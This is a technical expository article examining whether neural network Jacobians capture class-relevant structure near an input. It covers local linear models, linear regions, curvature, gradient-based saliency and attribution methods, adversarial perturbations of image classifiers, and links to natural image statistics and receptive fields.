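# Whether Neural Network Jacobians Encode Class-Relevant Local Structure

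## The Jacobian of a classifier and the claim made about it

The Jacobian of a neural network is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, taken at one input. For an image classifier, each entry is the rate at which one class's score changes as one pixel changes. Researchers use these derivatives to explain individual classifications and to find small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. More recently, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) used Jacobians averaged over a thousand prompts to read the internal states of language models. Much of this work assumes, often without stating it, that the Jacobian at an input describes what the network has learned about the class near that input.

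### Logits, gates and the local linear model

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel values, and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities.

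Between input and logits, the network alternates linear maps with a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its derivative is 1 on the positive side and 0 on the negative side, so each hidden unit behaves like a gate that is either open or shut. Once x has fixed the gates, only linear algebra remains. The weight matrices of the layers multiply into a single matrix, and the biases combine into a single vector:

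f(x) = J(x)x + b(x)

Here J(x) is the Jacobian, with one row per class and one column per input coordinate, and b(x) is an offset. Row c is the class gradient of class c, the derivative of that class's logit with respect to every input coordinate. For fixed x, the function J(x)z + b(x) of a nearby point z is the local linear model at x. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, point out that for ReLU networks this model is exact when the change in input is small enough that no gate flips. With smooth activation functions, it is an approximation whose error shrinks with the square of the change. They also note that the Jacobian's size depends only on the numbers of inputs and classes, so one can compare the Jacobians of networks with different architectures.

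### A network small enough to differentiate by hand

Take two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two classes:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 1)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y₁ = 3h₁ − h₂
y₂ = −3h₁ + 2h₂

At A = (2, −2), the first unit receives 1 and the second receives −1, so only the first gate is open. Substituting h₂ = 0 gives y₁ = 3x₁ − 3 and y₂ = −3x₁ + 3. The class gradients are the coefficients, (3, 0) and (−3, 0). At B = (0, 2), the first unit receives −1 and the second receives 1, so h₁ = 0 and the logits become y₁ = −x₁ − x₂ + 1 and y₂ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2. At C = (2, 0), both gates are open and the Jacobian is the sum of the Jacobians at A and B.

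| Input | Open units | Logits | Class 1 gradient | Class 2 gradient | Offset b(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, −2) | first | (3, −3) | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | (−3, 3) |
| B = (0, 2) | second | (−1, 2) | (−1, −1) | (2, 2) | (1, −2) |
| C = (2, 0) | both | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | (−2, 1) |

Raising x₁ raises the class 1 logit at A and lowers it at B because a different gate is open at each point. A class gradient therefore depends on both the class and the input.

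The zeros at A deserve a second look. They mean that a small change in x₂ does nothing there, and this is correct. But hold x₁ at 2 and keep raising x₂. Once x₂ passes −1 the second gate opens, the class 1 logit starts to fall and the class 2 logit to rise. At x₂ = 1 the two are equal, and beyond that the network predicts class 2. Along this line x₂ alone settles the class, and its derivative at A is zero. (How far one can go before a gate flips, that is, how large the linear regions of real networks are, is an empirical matter.)

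The offset is easy to forget because saliency methods discard it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation*, measured what each term contributes by classifying with J(x)x alone and then with b(x) alone. For a small fully connected network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, J(x)x alone classified 97.9% of test images correctly, compared with 98.2% for the whole network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where guessing would score 10%, b(x) contributed more than J(x)x. A ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, scored 92.2% in full, 18.2% with J(x)x alone and 87.6% with b(x) alone.

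These figures are weaker evidence against the Jacobian than they seem. The offset b(x) also carries plenty of information about the image, because the same gates that shape J(x) determine which biases get through. The split also depends on where the pixel scale has its zero. Shifting every input by a constant vector moves part of J(x)x into b(x) but leaves J(x) unchanged. The figures do show that the Jacobian alone is not the local linear model, and that for a modern image network one cannot in general recover the prediction from it.

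### Singular vectors of a two-by-two matrix

A Jacobian can be split into rows or factored by singular value decomposition. *Differential Functionalism* (Balduzzi, 2026), a paper that relates Jacobians to the structure of experience, describes this decomposition as a rotation of the input, a separate rescaling along each rotated axis, and a rotation into output coordinates. The rescaling factors are the singular values. The input directions are the right singular vectors, and the output directions paired with them are the left singular vectors.

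At C the Jacobian has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). It maps the direction (1, −1) to (3, −3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, 1) unchanged. The two input directions are at right angles, and so are the two outputs, so scaling them to length one gives the singular vectors, with singular values 3 and 1. Each input direction matches its output direction only because this matrix is symmetric. At A, the Jacobian maps (1, 0) to (3, −3), with singular value 3√2, or about 4.2, and maps (0, 1) to zero.

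Moving along the weaker direction at C, (1, 1), raises both logits by the same amount. Softmax ignores such a shift, so the class probabilities do not change. The class 1 gradient at C, (2, −1), has a component in this direction, since it equals 1.5 times (1, −1) plus 0.5 times (1, 1). A class gradient can thus include a component that does nothing to separate the class from the other classes.

Trained networks respond strongly to changes in only a few input directions. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports that for a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs, typically only 10 to 15 singular values of the Jacobian up to the last hidden layer are clearly above zero. Effective rank is a single number that summarizes how many singular values are large. Balduzzi's version is (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴, where the σᵢ are the singular values. It is about 1.2 at C and exactly 1 at A and B.

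### How software computes Jacobians

Software seldom builds the whole matrix. JAX, a library for automatic differentiation, instead uses two operations described in its documentation. A Jacobian-vector product, J(x)v, carries a direction v forward through the network alongside the ordinary computation. If v has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the result is one column, the effect of one pixel on every logit. A vector-Jacobian product, uᵀJ(x), runs backwards from the outputs, and with a single 1 in u it returns one row, a class gradient. Either product takes about as much computation as three evaluations of the network. The forward version doesn't need to store intermediate values, while the memory for the backward version grows with the network's depth.

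A classifier with 1,000 classes and colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so its full Jacobian at one image has about 150 million entries. Computing it takes 1,000 backward products or 150,528 forward ones. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the general number of operations in forward mode as on the order of MD² + KD³ for K layers of width D and M outputs. Srinivas and Fleuret wanted to train one network to match another's Jacobian but found that the full matrix took too much computation, so they used only the row for the correct class or, without labels, the row for the largest output. Alternating forward and backward products until the direction settles gives the leading singular vectors without the full matrix. In papers, "the gradient" of a classifier usually means one row of the Jacobian.

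### Adversarial examples and the data manifold

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the network misclassify it. The Jacobian shows which direction to move the input. At C, class 1 leads by 3, and the difference between the two class gradients is (3, −3). The shortest move that erases the lead goes in the opposite direction, shifting C by (−0.5, 0.5), a distance of about 0.7, to a point where both logits equal 0.5. Moving slightly further changes the prediction. *The Neural Echo* (2026) treats saliency maps and adversarial perturbations as two uses of the same matrix, the first to trace a logit back to the pixels and the second to follow a pixel change forward to the logits. *Neural Expansion* proves a matching lower bound on the size of the perturbation. If the linear approximation holds up to a small error, any perturbation that changes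 the class must be at least as long as the margin (the lead of the correct logit over the runner-up) minus that error, divided by the product of the largest singular value and a constant from the last layer.

Adversarial training makes such attacks harder. It searches for the perturbation, within a fixed size, that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the perturbed image. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compare networks trained this way, which they call robust, with ordinary ones. This comparison recurs throughout the literature on gradients because the two kinds of network can have very different Jacobians at similar inputs.

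Nearly all possible combinations of values in an image of 3,072 numbers would look like static. The manifold hypothesis holds that real data lie near a surface of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. The directions along this surface at a given point form its tangent space. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, warn that this picture requires a dense enough sample and data with a continuous structure. It does not apply to a task like modular addition, where the inputs are discrete symbols with nothing between them.

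### The origin of gradient explanations

Gradients were used to explain classifiers before deep networks became dominant. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed the gradient of the class probability as an "explanation vector" for any classifier. They tested it on a support vector machine (a kernel-based classifier) that distinguished images of the digits 2 and 8. Because that machine returns no probabilities, they fitted a smooth substitute that disagreed with it on 2% of the test digits. Moving a 2 along its vector often filled in the strokes it lacked to become an 8, though other digits never reached the opposite class. The vector could therefore be large where the image was blank, because the absence of those strokes was part of why the digit was classified as a 2.

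Their chemical example is more persuasive because the gradients could be checked against known chemistry. A Gaussian process classifier used counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether compounds cause mutations. Of ten substructures that chemists already knew to be toxic, nine had predominantly positive gradients. The gradients also matched a known exception. Epoxide groups usually make a compound mutagenic, but not in steroids, where their gradients were just below zero.

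Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced the class saliency map for deep image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They started from a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of pixels, and took the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, so they approximated it near the image with a linear model, its first-order Taylor expansion. The weights of this model are the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, which one backward pass computes. For each pixel, the map shows the largest absolute derivative among the three colour channels.

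Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the logit, whereas Baehrens and colleagues had differentiated the probability. With two classes, the gradient of the first probability is the product of the two probabilities times the difference between the two logit gradients. In the hand-computed network, this is about (0.14, −0.14) at C and (0.015, 0) at A. The prediction at A is more confident, so its probability gradient is much smaller, even though the class 1 logit is steeper there. The probability gradient also depends on the other class's logit. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to avoid this when they generated images typical of a class, because one can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other logits.

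They wrote that one can expect high-gradient pixels, which need to change least to affect the score most, to lie on the object. They tested the maps on object localisation in a 2013 competition and reached 46.4% error, while the winner, trained on object locations, reached 29.9%. That is respectable for a network trained only on image labels. But a colour segmentation step had first spread each map over the rest of the object, so the score does not isolate the gradient's contribution.

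### The claim and the questions inside it

The general claim is that the Jacobian can stand in for a model of the class near an input, so that the class gradient shows what the network treats as that class there. This claim is still taught. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says that the network pays attention to the pixels for which the cat score has a large derivative, and it suggests estimating the derivative by removing a cat's whiskers or changing its colour. Those are large edits, and a derivative describes infinitesimal ones, so the advice assumes that the local linear model stays accurate for large changes to the input.

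Balduzzi asks how closely a network's Jacobian resembles a dog when the input is a picture of a dog. He bases his answer on the fact that, in a ReLU network without biases, each logit equals the dot product of its class gradient with the input. If the network classifies the picture as a dog, the dog class's gradient therefore has the largest dot product with it. He stresses that this identity is not trivial, since it fails for sigmoid units, but it also holds for an untrained ReLU network with random weights. A dot product can also be large because the gradient is long, even if the gradient barely resembles the input. Biases break the identity. At A in the hand-computed network, the dot product for class 1 is 6 and the logit is 3.

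It helps to split the claim into three questions, since different evidence bears on each:

- The prediction question: does the Jacobian predict how the outputs change when the input changes? One can check this with the network alone, by comparing J(x)v with the actual change in the logits after a step v. For tiny steps the definition of a derivative guarantees the answer, and the dispute is over larger ones.
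- The evidence question: does the Jacobian mark the parts of the input that carry information about the class? This concerns the data as well as the network. Shah and colleagues state the usual assumption outright, that coordinates with larger gradients matter more for the prediction, and then test whether such coordinates are the ones that help to tell the classes apart.
- The appearance question: do the directions in the Jacobian look like features of the class? Here one needs human judges or some measure of similarity to images.

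Baehrens and colleagues give an example in which the first two answers differ. Three clusters of points lie in a row, the middle one belonging to one class and the outer two to another, so only the horizontal coordinate carries information about the class. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of its class is at its peak, so the gradient is zero in every direction. This correctly predicts that a tiny step in any direction leaves the probability unchanged to first order, but it is useless as a guide to the evidence because the horizontal coordinate gets the same zero as the irrelevant vertical one. The paper therefore uses second derivatives, which recover the horizontal axis but not a sign, since moving either way along it leads out of the class. Second derivatives also fail where the probability is flat over a whole region.

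A Jacobian row can also resemble the input without being evidence that the classifier has picked out class-relevant structure. Walker and colleagues study classifiers whose Jacobian rows at each training point are multiples of that point, so each row works as a template of the input. For a photo of a dog, such a row would look like the photo itself, but it would give a bright patch of sky the same weight as an equally bright patch of the dog.

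## How far from an input the linear approximation holds

The linear approximation predicts the network's output accurately if the step from the input is small enough. In a ReLU network, how small the step must be depends on how far the input is from a point where a unit switches on or off. In a network with smooth activation functions, it depends on curvature, the rate at which the derivatives change.

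### Linear regions

The list of gates open at an input is its activation pattern. The inputs that share a pattern, and with it a Jacobian and an offset, make up a linear region. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, show that each region is a convex polyhedron. While no gate flips, the number z that arrives at a hidden unit is an affine function of the network's input, so requiring z to keep its sign restricts the input to one side of a flat wall. The region is the overlap of these half-spaces, one per unit. The distance from x to a unit's wall is |z| / ‖∇z‖, where ∇z is the gradient of z with respect to the input. The smallest of these distances is the radius within which the Jacobian is certain to stay the same. (Crossing a wall does not always change the Jacobian, since the unit behind it may have no open path to the output.)

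In the hand-computed network, both hidden units receive 1 at C = (2, 0). Their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with lengths 1 and √2, so the boundaries of the linear region are 1 and about 0.7 away. The distances at A = (2, −2) are the same. The local linear model at A predicts that the class changes at x₁ = 1, a distance of 1. But in the real network both logits are zero there, and they stay tied as x₁ falls further. The nearest inputs it assigns to class 2 are about 2.2 away, around (1, 0), in a different linear region. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) explains that the smallest perturbation that changes the class is easy to find within one linear region, but sometimes the region contains no such perturbation.

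Real networks have many linear regions, and the number grows exponentially with input dimension and network size (*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, 2026). Patel and Montúfar (2024) point out in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* that only unusual weights reach the theoretical maximum. For random weights, under reasonable conditions, the expected number is at most the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension. For an image network with 10,000 units and 3,072 inputs, this bound is still a number with more than 12,000 digits.

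The density of walls between linear regions near real data matters more than the total amount of wall. Patel and Montúfar define this density by adding a little random noise to the biases, which shifts the walls, and averaging the amount of wall close to each data point. A unit contributes more if its pre-activation z is near zero and has a large gradient. They also reproduced an earlier finding that, late in training, the number of regions near the training data falls while the network becomes harder to attack. The distance over which the Jacobian is exact can therefore grow during training, even after the network has fitted its data.

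Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, counted linear regions directly on a two-dimensional slice of input space, the plane through three images of different classes. A small classifier with 88% accuracy on MNIST had 12,817 regions in its slice, and one with 80% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, had 78,178. A region of average area was about 1/110 as wide as the slice in the first case and 1/280 in the second. A slice can overstate the distance from an image to the nearest region boundary, because that boundary may lie in a direction outside the plane. Networks trained with SimCLR, a method that learns without labels by matching altered versions of the same image, had fewer regions (4,297 on MNIST and 8,080 on Fashion-MNIST) and accuracy four to five points lower.

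The linear approximation can remain useful beyond the small region where it is exact. The network's output does not jump at a wall between regions, because the unit that switches on or off there has an output of zero. Only the slope changes, by the contribution of the paths through that unit. In the two-unit network, a single flip changes the class 1 gradient from (3, 0) to (2, −1), but in a network with many thousands of units, one flip may hardly matter. The accuracy of the approximation depends on how these changes add up over many walls. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that, for convolutional networks with random weights, the gradient changes little within a ball around the input with high probability. Training can alter this, so for trained networks one has to measure how much the gradient changes.

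### Curvature and the size of the error

For a smooth network, the Taylor expansion of a logit f gives the error of the linear model:

f(x + v) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·v + ½ vᵀHv + smaller terms

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and ½ vᵀHv is the leading error term. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the error after a step of length r is at most ½βr². If the step follows the gradient, the predicted change is gr, where g is the gradient's length, so the error is at most a fraction βr/(2g) of the prediction. The error is therefore below 10% of the prediction whenever r is below 0.2g/β. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, g and β are both 2, so this limit is 0.2. A step of 0.2 has a predicted change of 0.4 and a true change of 0.44, an error of exactly 10%.

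How far the linear approximation holds also depends on the direction of the step. A step at right angles to the gradient has a predicted change of zero, so any curvature in that direction makes the error infinite relative to the prediction. Where the gradient is zero, as at the centre of the middle cluster in the example from Baehrens and colleagues, this happens in every direction.

Curvature also matters when one has to estimate a linear model from the outputs at perturbed inputs. *LAMP* (2025), which does this with language models, derives the perturbation radius that minimizes expected error and discards perturbations beyond it. The radius shrinks as curvature or the number of samples grows.

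In a ReLU network, the Hessian is zero inside each linear region, and the slope changes only at the boundaries between regions. A computed Hessian would therefore miss the network's nonlinearity, which has to be measured with finite steps. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) took such steps in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* to test the linearity of the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. They searched for the perturbation of at most 8/255 per pixel at which the true loss differed most from its linear prediction. They used CIFAR-10 training images and a wide residual network, adversarially trained with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 gradient steps to find each perturbation.

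In networks adversarially trained with one or two attack steps, the largest error in the linear approximation to the loss was on the order of 10. With four or more steps, it was on the order of 0.1. An error of 10 in the loss corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in the probability of the correct class, and an error of 0.1 to a factor of about 1.1. The networks trained with one or two steps had learned a loss surface so convoluted that following its gradient no longer led to adversarial examples, although these still existed. Because all five networks had the same architecture, this is strong evidence that the useful range of the Jacobian depends on training. However, all five had some adversarial training, so the figures don't show how large the error is in a network trained without it.

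Qin and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty on this error. Against their strongest attack, one such network classified 51.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 48.8% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. The gain is modest, but the network's accuracy also varied less between attacks. It fell by about 3 points from the weakest attack to the strongest, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell by about 8.

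### Decision boundaries around CIFAR-10 images

Mapping where the predicted class changes also shows how far a local description extends. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, did this for 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class. They used ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. For every image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the class, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on until they had 50 directions. They also used binary search to locate the boundary along 100 random directions in the subspace that these perturbations span.

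The distance grew more slowly than the number of dimensions, and most of the growth came in the first few dimensions. The table shows the accuracy remaining after a perturbation of a given length, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Training | Length | First direction | Tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% |
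| Adversarial | 0 | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 2.7% | 17.3% |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over the 3,072 inputs, shifts each value by 0.0045, little more than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. For most images, changes of about this length cross into another class in at least ten mutually perpendicular directions for the ordinary network. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions rather than being isolated points or the result of sharp spikes in the decision boundary.

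The boundary usually stayed close between the chosen directions as well, though in some images it extended much further out. These distances are probably biased low because the researchers counted a boundary point only if its pixel values were valid, and in some subspaces only 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network met that condition. They also selected the subspaces for closeness to the boundary, so the distances don't apply to random directions in the whole input space.

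Measuring curvature requires second derivatives, so these networks used ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The paper computes the principal curvatures at points on the boundary, which measure how much the boundary bends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. It describes the sample as 50 boundary points in one place and as ten directions for each of 50 images in another. Every point had both positive and negative curvatures, so the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. After adversarial training the boundary was flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. The difference was smaller in random subspaces than in those the search had found. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture did, although the curvature check on the larger architecture covered only ten images.

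The flatter the boundary, the less the gradient of the difference between two logits changes direction along it. The logits can still be nonlinear. For example, if the logit difference is an increasing function of a weighted sum of pixels, its boundary is perfectly flat, but the difference can rise steeply in one place and level off in another. The curvature results are therefore stronger evidence that the gradient's direction stays constant than that its length does, and they apply to points on the boundary rather than to the image where the Jacobian is normally computed.

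### Saturation and averaged gradients

Where a function levels off, its gradient can be misleading, even in one dimension. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although moving from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The zero gradient correctly predicts no change for any step from x = 2 that stays above 1, but for a step back to 0, the local linear model gives 1 when the output is 0. The gradient is entirely wrong as a measure of what x contributed to the output. This problem is called saturation. Two methods from 2017, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, address the limits of a single gradient by averaging gradients over many points.

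Integrated Gradients needs a baseline input u, often an all-black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from u to x and multiplies each coordinate of the average by that coordinate's change:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − uᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (u + α(x − u)) dα

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses this formula with a zero baseline and approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. In the saturation example with u = 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by 2 gives 1, the full rise in output. The contributions always add up to f(x) − f(u), a property called completeness. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) relies on completeness to compare hidden units in different layers, since the contributions within each layer add up to a change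 in the same output.

The method also gives x₂ a nonzero attribution in the hand-computed network, even though x₂ has no local effect at A. With A as the baseline and (2, 1) as the input, x₂ receives −2 for class 1 and +4 for class 2, which equal the changes in the two logits.

The averaged gradient describes how the network's output changes along one path from the baseline to x, not how the network behaves near x, and the resulting attribution depends on the baseline. In the saturation example, a baseline of 1 gives an attribution of zero. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero, even if the network relies on that pixel being black. The averaged gradient defines a linear function that matches the network at both ends of the path but may not match it anywhere else. In the saturation example, this function is 0.5x, which equals 0.5 at x = 1, where f is 1.

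SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), one of its main motives is that raw gradient maps are unstable, so two maps can differ far out of proportion to the distance between their inputs. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tries to solve the problem that changes too small to see can alter an attribution map while the prediction stays the same. This kind of instability is inherent in a ReLU network because the gradient jumps at the boundaries between its linear regions.

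Because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average, SmoothGrad with Gaussian noise ξ estimates the gradient of a blurred function, f̃(x) = E[f(x + ξ)], where E denotes the average over the noise. At x = 2 in the saturation example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 moves the input below the bend 16% of the time, so the smoothed gradient is 0.16. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it is only 0.02. The repair therefore depends on the noise being wide enough to reach the sloping part. Blurring also changes the function's output, which at x = 2 falls from 1 to 0.92 with the wider noise.

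Blurring does guarantee stability: if the original gradient is never longer than α and the noise has standard deviation σ, the smoothed gradient changes by at most about 0.8α/σ per unit of distance. But the smoothed gradient is also less local, because it averages over copies far from the image. In 3,072 dimensions, noise of 0.1 per pixel value moves a typical copy 5.5 away. That is more than 20 times the length of the perturbation (0.25) that was enough to defeat the ordinary network of Paiton and colleagues, although the noise is in random directions and the perturbation's direction was chosen.

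### The step size a local reading supports

A gradient without a stated range may carry no information about any other input. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if the functions consistent with it are less able to fit random labels than the functions consistent with the prediction alone. Among all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1, the gradient is not informative, because one can change any such function in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the input to give it the required gradient without changing it elsewhere. Limiting the gradient's length does not make it informative, but limiting both its length and how fast it changes does. Reporting a radius and a bound on how fast the gradient changes within it also makes the explanation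 informative.

The theorem covers the worst case for an arbitrary differentiable function, and a trained network need not behave that badly. But researchers seldom know the constants that would rule the worst case out. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes such constants as generally intractable for deep networks.

In practice, the linear approximation should be relied on only for step sizes that have been checked. For a ReLU network, the formula of Lee and colleagues gives a radius within which the approximation is exact. Beyond that radius, one can compare J(x)v with the actual change in the logits for increasingly long steps v in the directions of interest, stopping when the error exceeds a chosen tolerance. For the networks that Qin and colleagues trained with four or more steps, the error in the loss stayed near 0.1 for changes of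 up to 8/255 per pixel. One should not assume a similar range for an ordinarily trained network without measuring it. None of these measurements cover an edit as large as removing a cat's whiskers, so finding its effect requires running the network on the edited image.

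## Natural image statistics and what neurons respond to

A linear approximation can be accurate even if its coefficients look like noise. The main reason to expect image structure in them comes from vision research. Natural images have regular statistics, and neurons in visual cortex and units in trained networks become tuned to them. The derivative of a unit's response with respect to the image is its local receptive field, the pattern of light and dark that drives it. This is a good reason to expect Jacobians to contain image structure, but a weaker reason to expect a classifier's Jacobian to contain the structure of its classes.

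### Correlated pixels and sparse edges

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually show the same surface and so have similar values. Where the surface ends, the brightness jumps and forms an edge. Edges take up little of the image, so a filter that detects them has a sparse response, meaning it responds weakly in most places and strongly in a few. Edges also depend on one another. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (Yun, Belsten et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that nearby edge segments in natural scenes tend to lie on a common curve.

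Correlations between pairs of pixels cannot by themselves explain why neurons detect edges. If the correlation depends only on the distance between two pixels, the patterns with the greatest variance are waves that run across the whole image. Principal component analysis finds these patterns, and Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, note that its filters tend to span the entire input. Neurons in primary visual cortex (V1) instead respond to small patches of the image.

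In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a preference for sparse responses is enough to produce edge filters. Their sparse coding model represents an image x as a weighted sum of patterns, which form the columns of a dictionary Φ. In the version that Yun and colleagues give, the model chooses the weights a that minimise

‖x − Φa‖² / (2σ²) + λ‖a‖₁

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total size of the weights, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Learning alternates between finding the weights for each image and improving the dictionary. On natural images, the dictionary converges to small oriented patterns that resemble the receptive fields of V1 cells.

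A bright line of eight pixels, each with value 1, shows why. A dictionary of single pixels needs eight weights of 1, for a total of 8. If the dictionary contains the line itself, scaled to unit norm, a single weight of √8, or about 2.8, reconstructs the image equally well. Patterns that recur in images therefore need less total weight when the dictionary contains them, and this does not depend on labels.

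### Localised filters without a preference for sparsity

Image classifiers also develop small, localised filters in their first layer, although nothing in their training rewards sparsity. Lufkin and colleagues studied how this happens in a single ReLU unit that learns to distinguish two kinds of signal. The signals differ only in how far the correlations between positions extend. Early in training, the unit's weights w approximately follow

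dw/dt ∝ φ(Σ₁w / √(wᵀΣ₁w)) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w

where Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the two classes and φ is a function applied to each entry. The second term limits the overall size of the weights, and the first determines their shape. If φ rises faster than a straight line, weights that are already large outgrow the rest, and the filter shrinks to a local bump. Otherwise the weights settle into a wave or stay flat.

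The shape of φ depends on the distribution of values at a single position, mainly through its excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian distribution, positive for one with heavy tails and −2 for a variable that only takes the values 1 and −1. In simulations, filters became localised when excess kurtosis was sufficiently negative. For the ±1 signals, the equation also predicted the exact position of the bump for 26 of 28 random starting points.

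The theory explains why filters are small, but not why they detect edges, since none of the simulated filters became selective for orientation. It also doesn't explain localisation in general. Independent component analysis, a close relative of sparse coding, produced localised filters on data with strongly positive excess kurtosis, while the networks produced waves on such data. For signals with elliptical distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian, the paper proves under mild conditions that the unit learns a wave regardless of kurtosis.

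In the experiment, both classes have the same distribution of values at each position, and this distribution determines whether the filter becomes localised. The most visible property of a classifier's filters, their localisation, can therefore come from something that does not distinguish its classes.

### The derivative as a local receptive field

A linear unit's receptive field is the list of weights it gives to the pixels. *Derivatives and Inverse of a Linear-Nonlinear Multi-Layer Spatial Vision Model* (Galan, Martinez-Garcia and colleagues, 2016) extends this definition to nonlinear models by taking the rows of the Jacobian as local receptive fields. "Local" here means that the field depends on the image being viewed, though it may cover a large part of that image.

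Their model uses divisive normalisation, in which the activity of neighbouring filters reduces a unit's response. This makes the shape of the unit's local receptive field depend on the background. A simple case is r = u₁ / (1 + u₁ + u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the outputs of two linear filters. At u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0, the derivatives of r with respect to u₁ and u₂ are 1/4 and −1/4, so the local receptive field is the first filter minus the second, equally weighted. At u₂ = 2, with u₁ still 1, the derivatives are 3/16 and −1/16, so the first filter has three times the weight of the second.

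Balduzzi applies the same idea to classifiers and calls a class gradient the local linear receptive field of the output unit. Such a gradient need not have any structure. He computed the gradient of a randomly initialised ReLU network with 24 hidden layers at 256 evenly spaced values of its single input, and it looked like white noise. Gradients at neighbouring inputs were almost perfectly correlated in networks with two layers but uncorrelated in networks with 24. This suggests that any consistency between the Jacobians of a deep fully connected network comes from training. Because the networks had only one input, the experiment cannot show what a gradient looks like as an image.

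In *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on 8,000 images per person to predict the brain scans of four people looking at photographs. They measured how much the Jacobian for each point in the brain varied over 1,000 test images. It varied least in V1, more in the intermediate areas V2 to V4, and most in higher areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. This fits the common view that V1 responds to simple features and later areas to more complex combinations.

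But the inputs to these networks were 768 features from CLIP, a large pretrained image model, and the derivatives are with respect to those features. A stable Jacobian for V1 therefore means that the predicted response is close to linear in CLIP's features. Because those features are a complicated function of the pixels, it does not reveal a receptive field in the image. The measure can also miss nonlinearity, because it is the standard deviation of the Jacobians' distances from their average. The function |x| has slope 1 or −1, so with equally many positive and negative inputs, every slope is at distance 1 from the average and the measure is zero.

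### Denoisers

Image structure is clearest in the Jacobians of denoisers. A denoiser estimates a clean image s from a noisy image x = s + n, where n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The output is the same size as the input, so the Jacobian is square, and each row describes how one output pixel depends on all the noisy pixels.

In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019), Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues removed every additive constant from several denoisers. The output is then exactly J(x)x, as in any ReLU network without biases. Even in denoisers that kept their biases, the offset b(x) was small at the noise levels used in training. In the ResNet18 classifier of Li and colleagues, by contrast, the offset alone was enough to recover most of the predictions.

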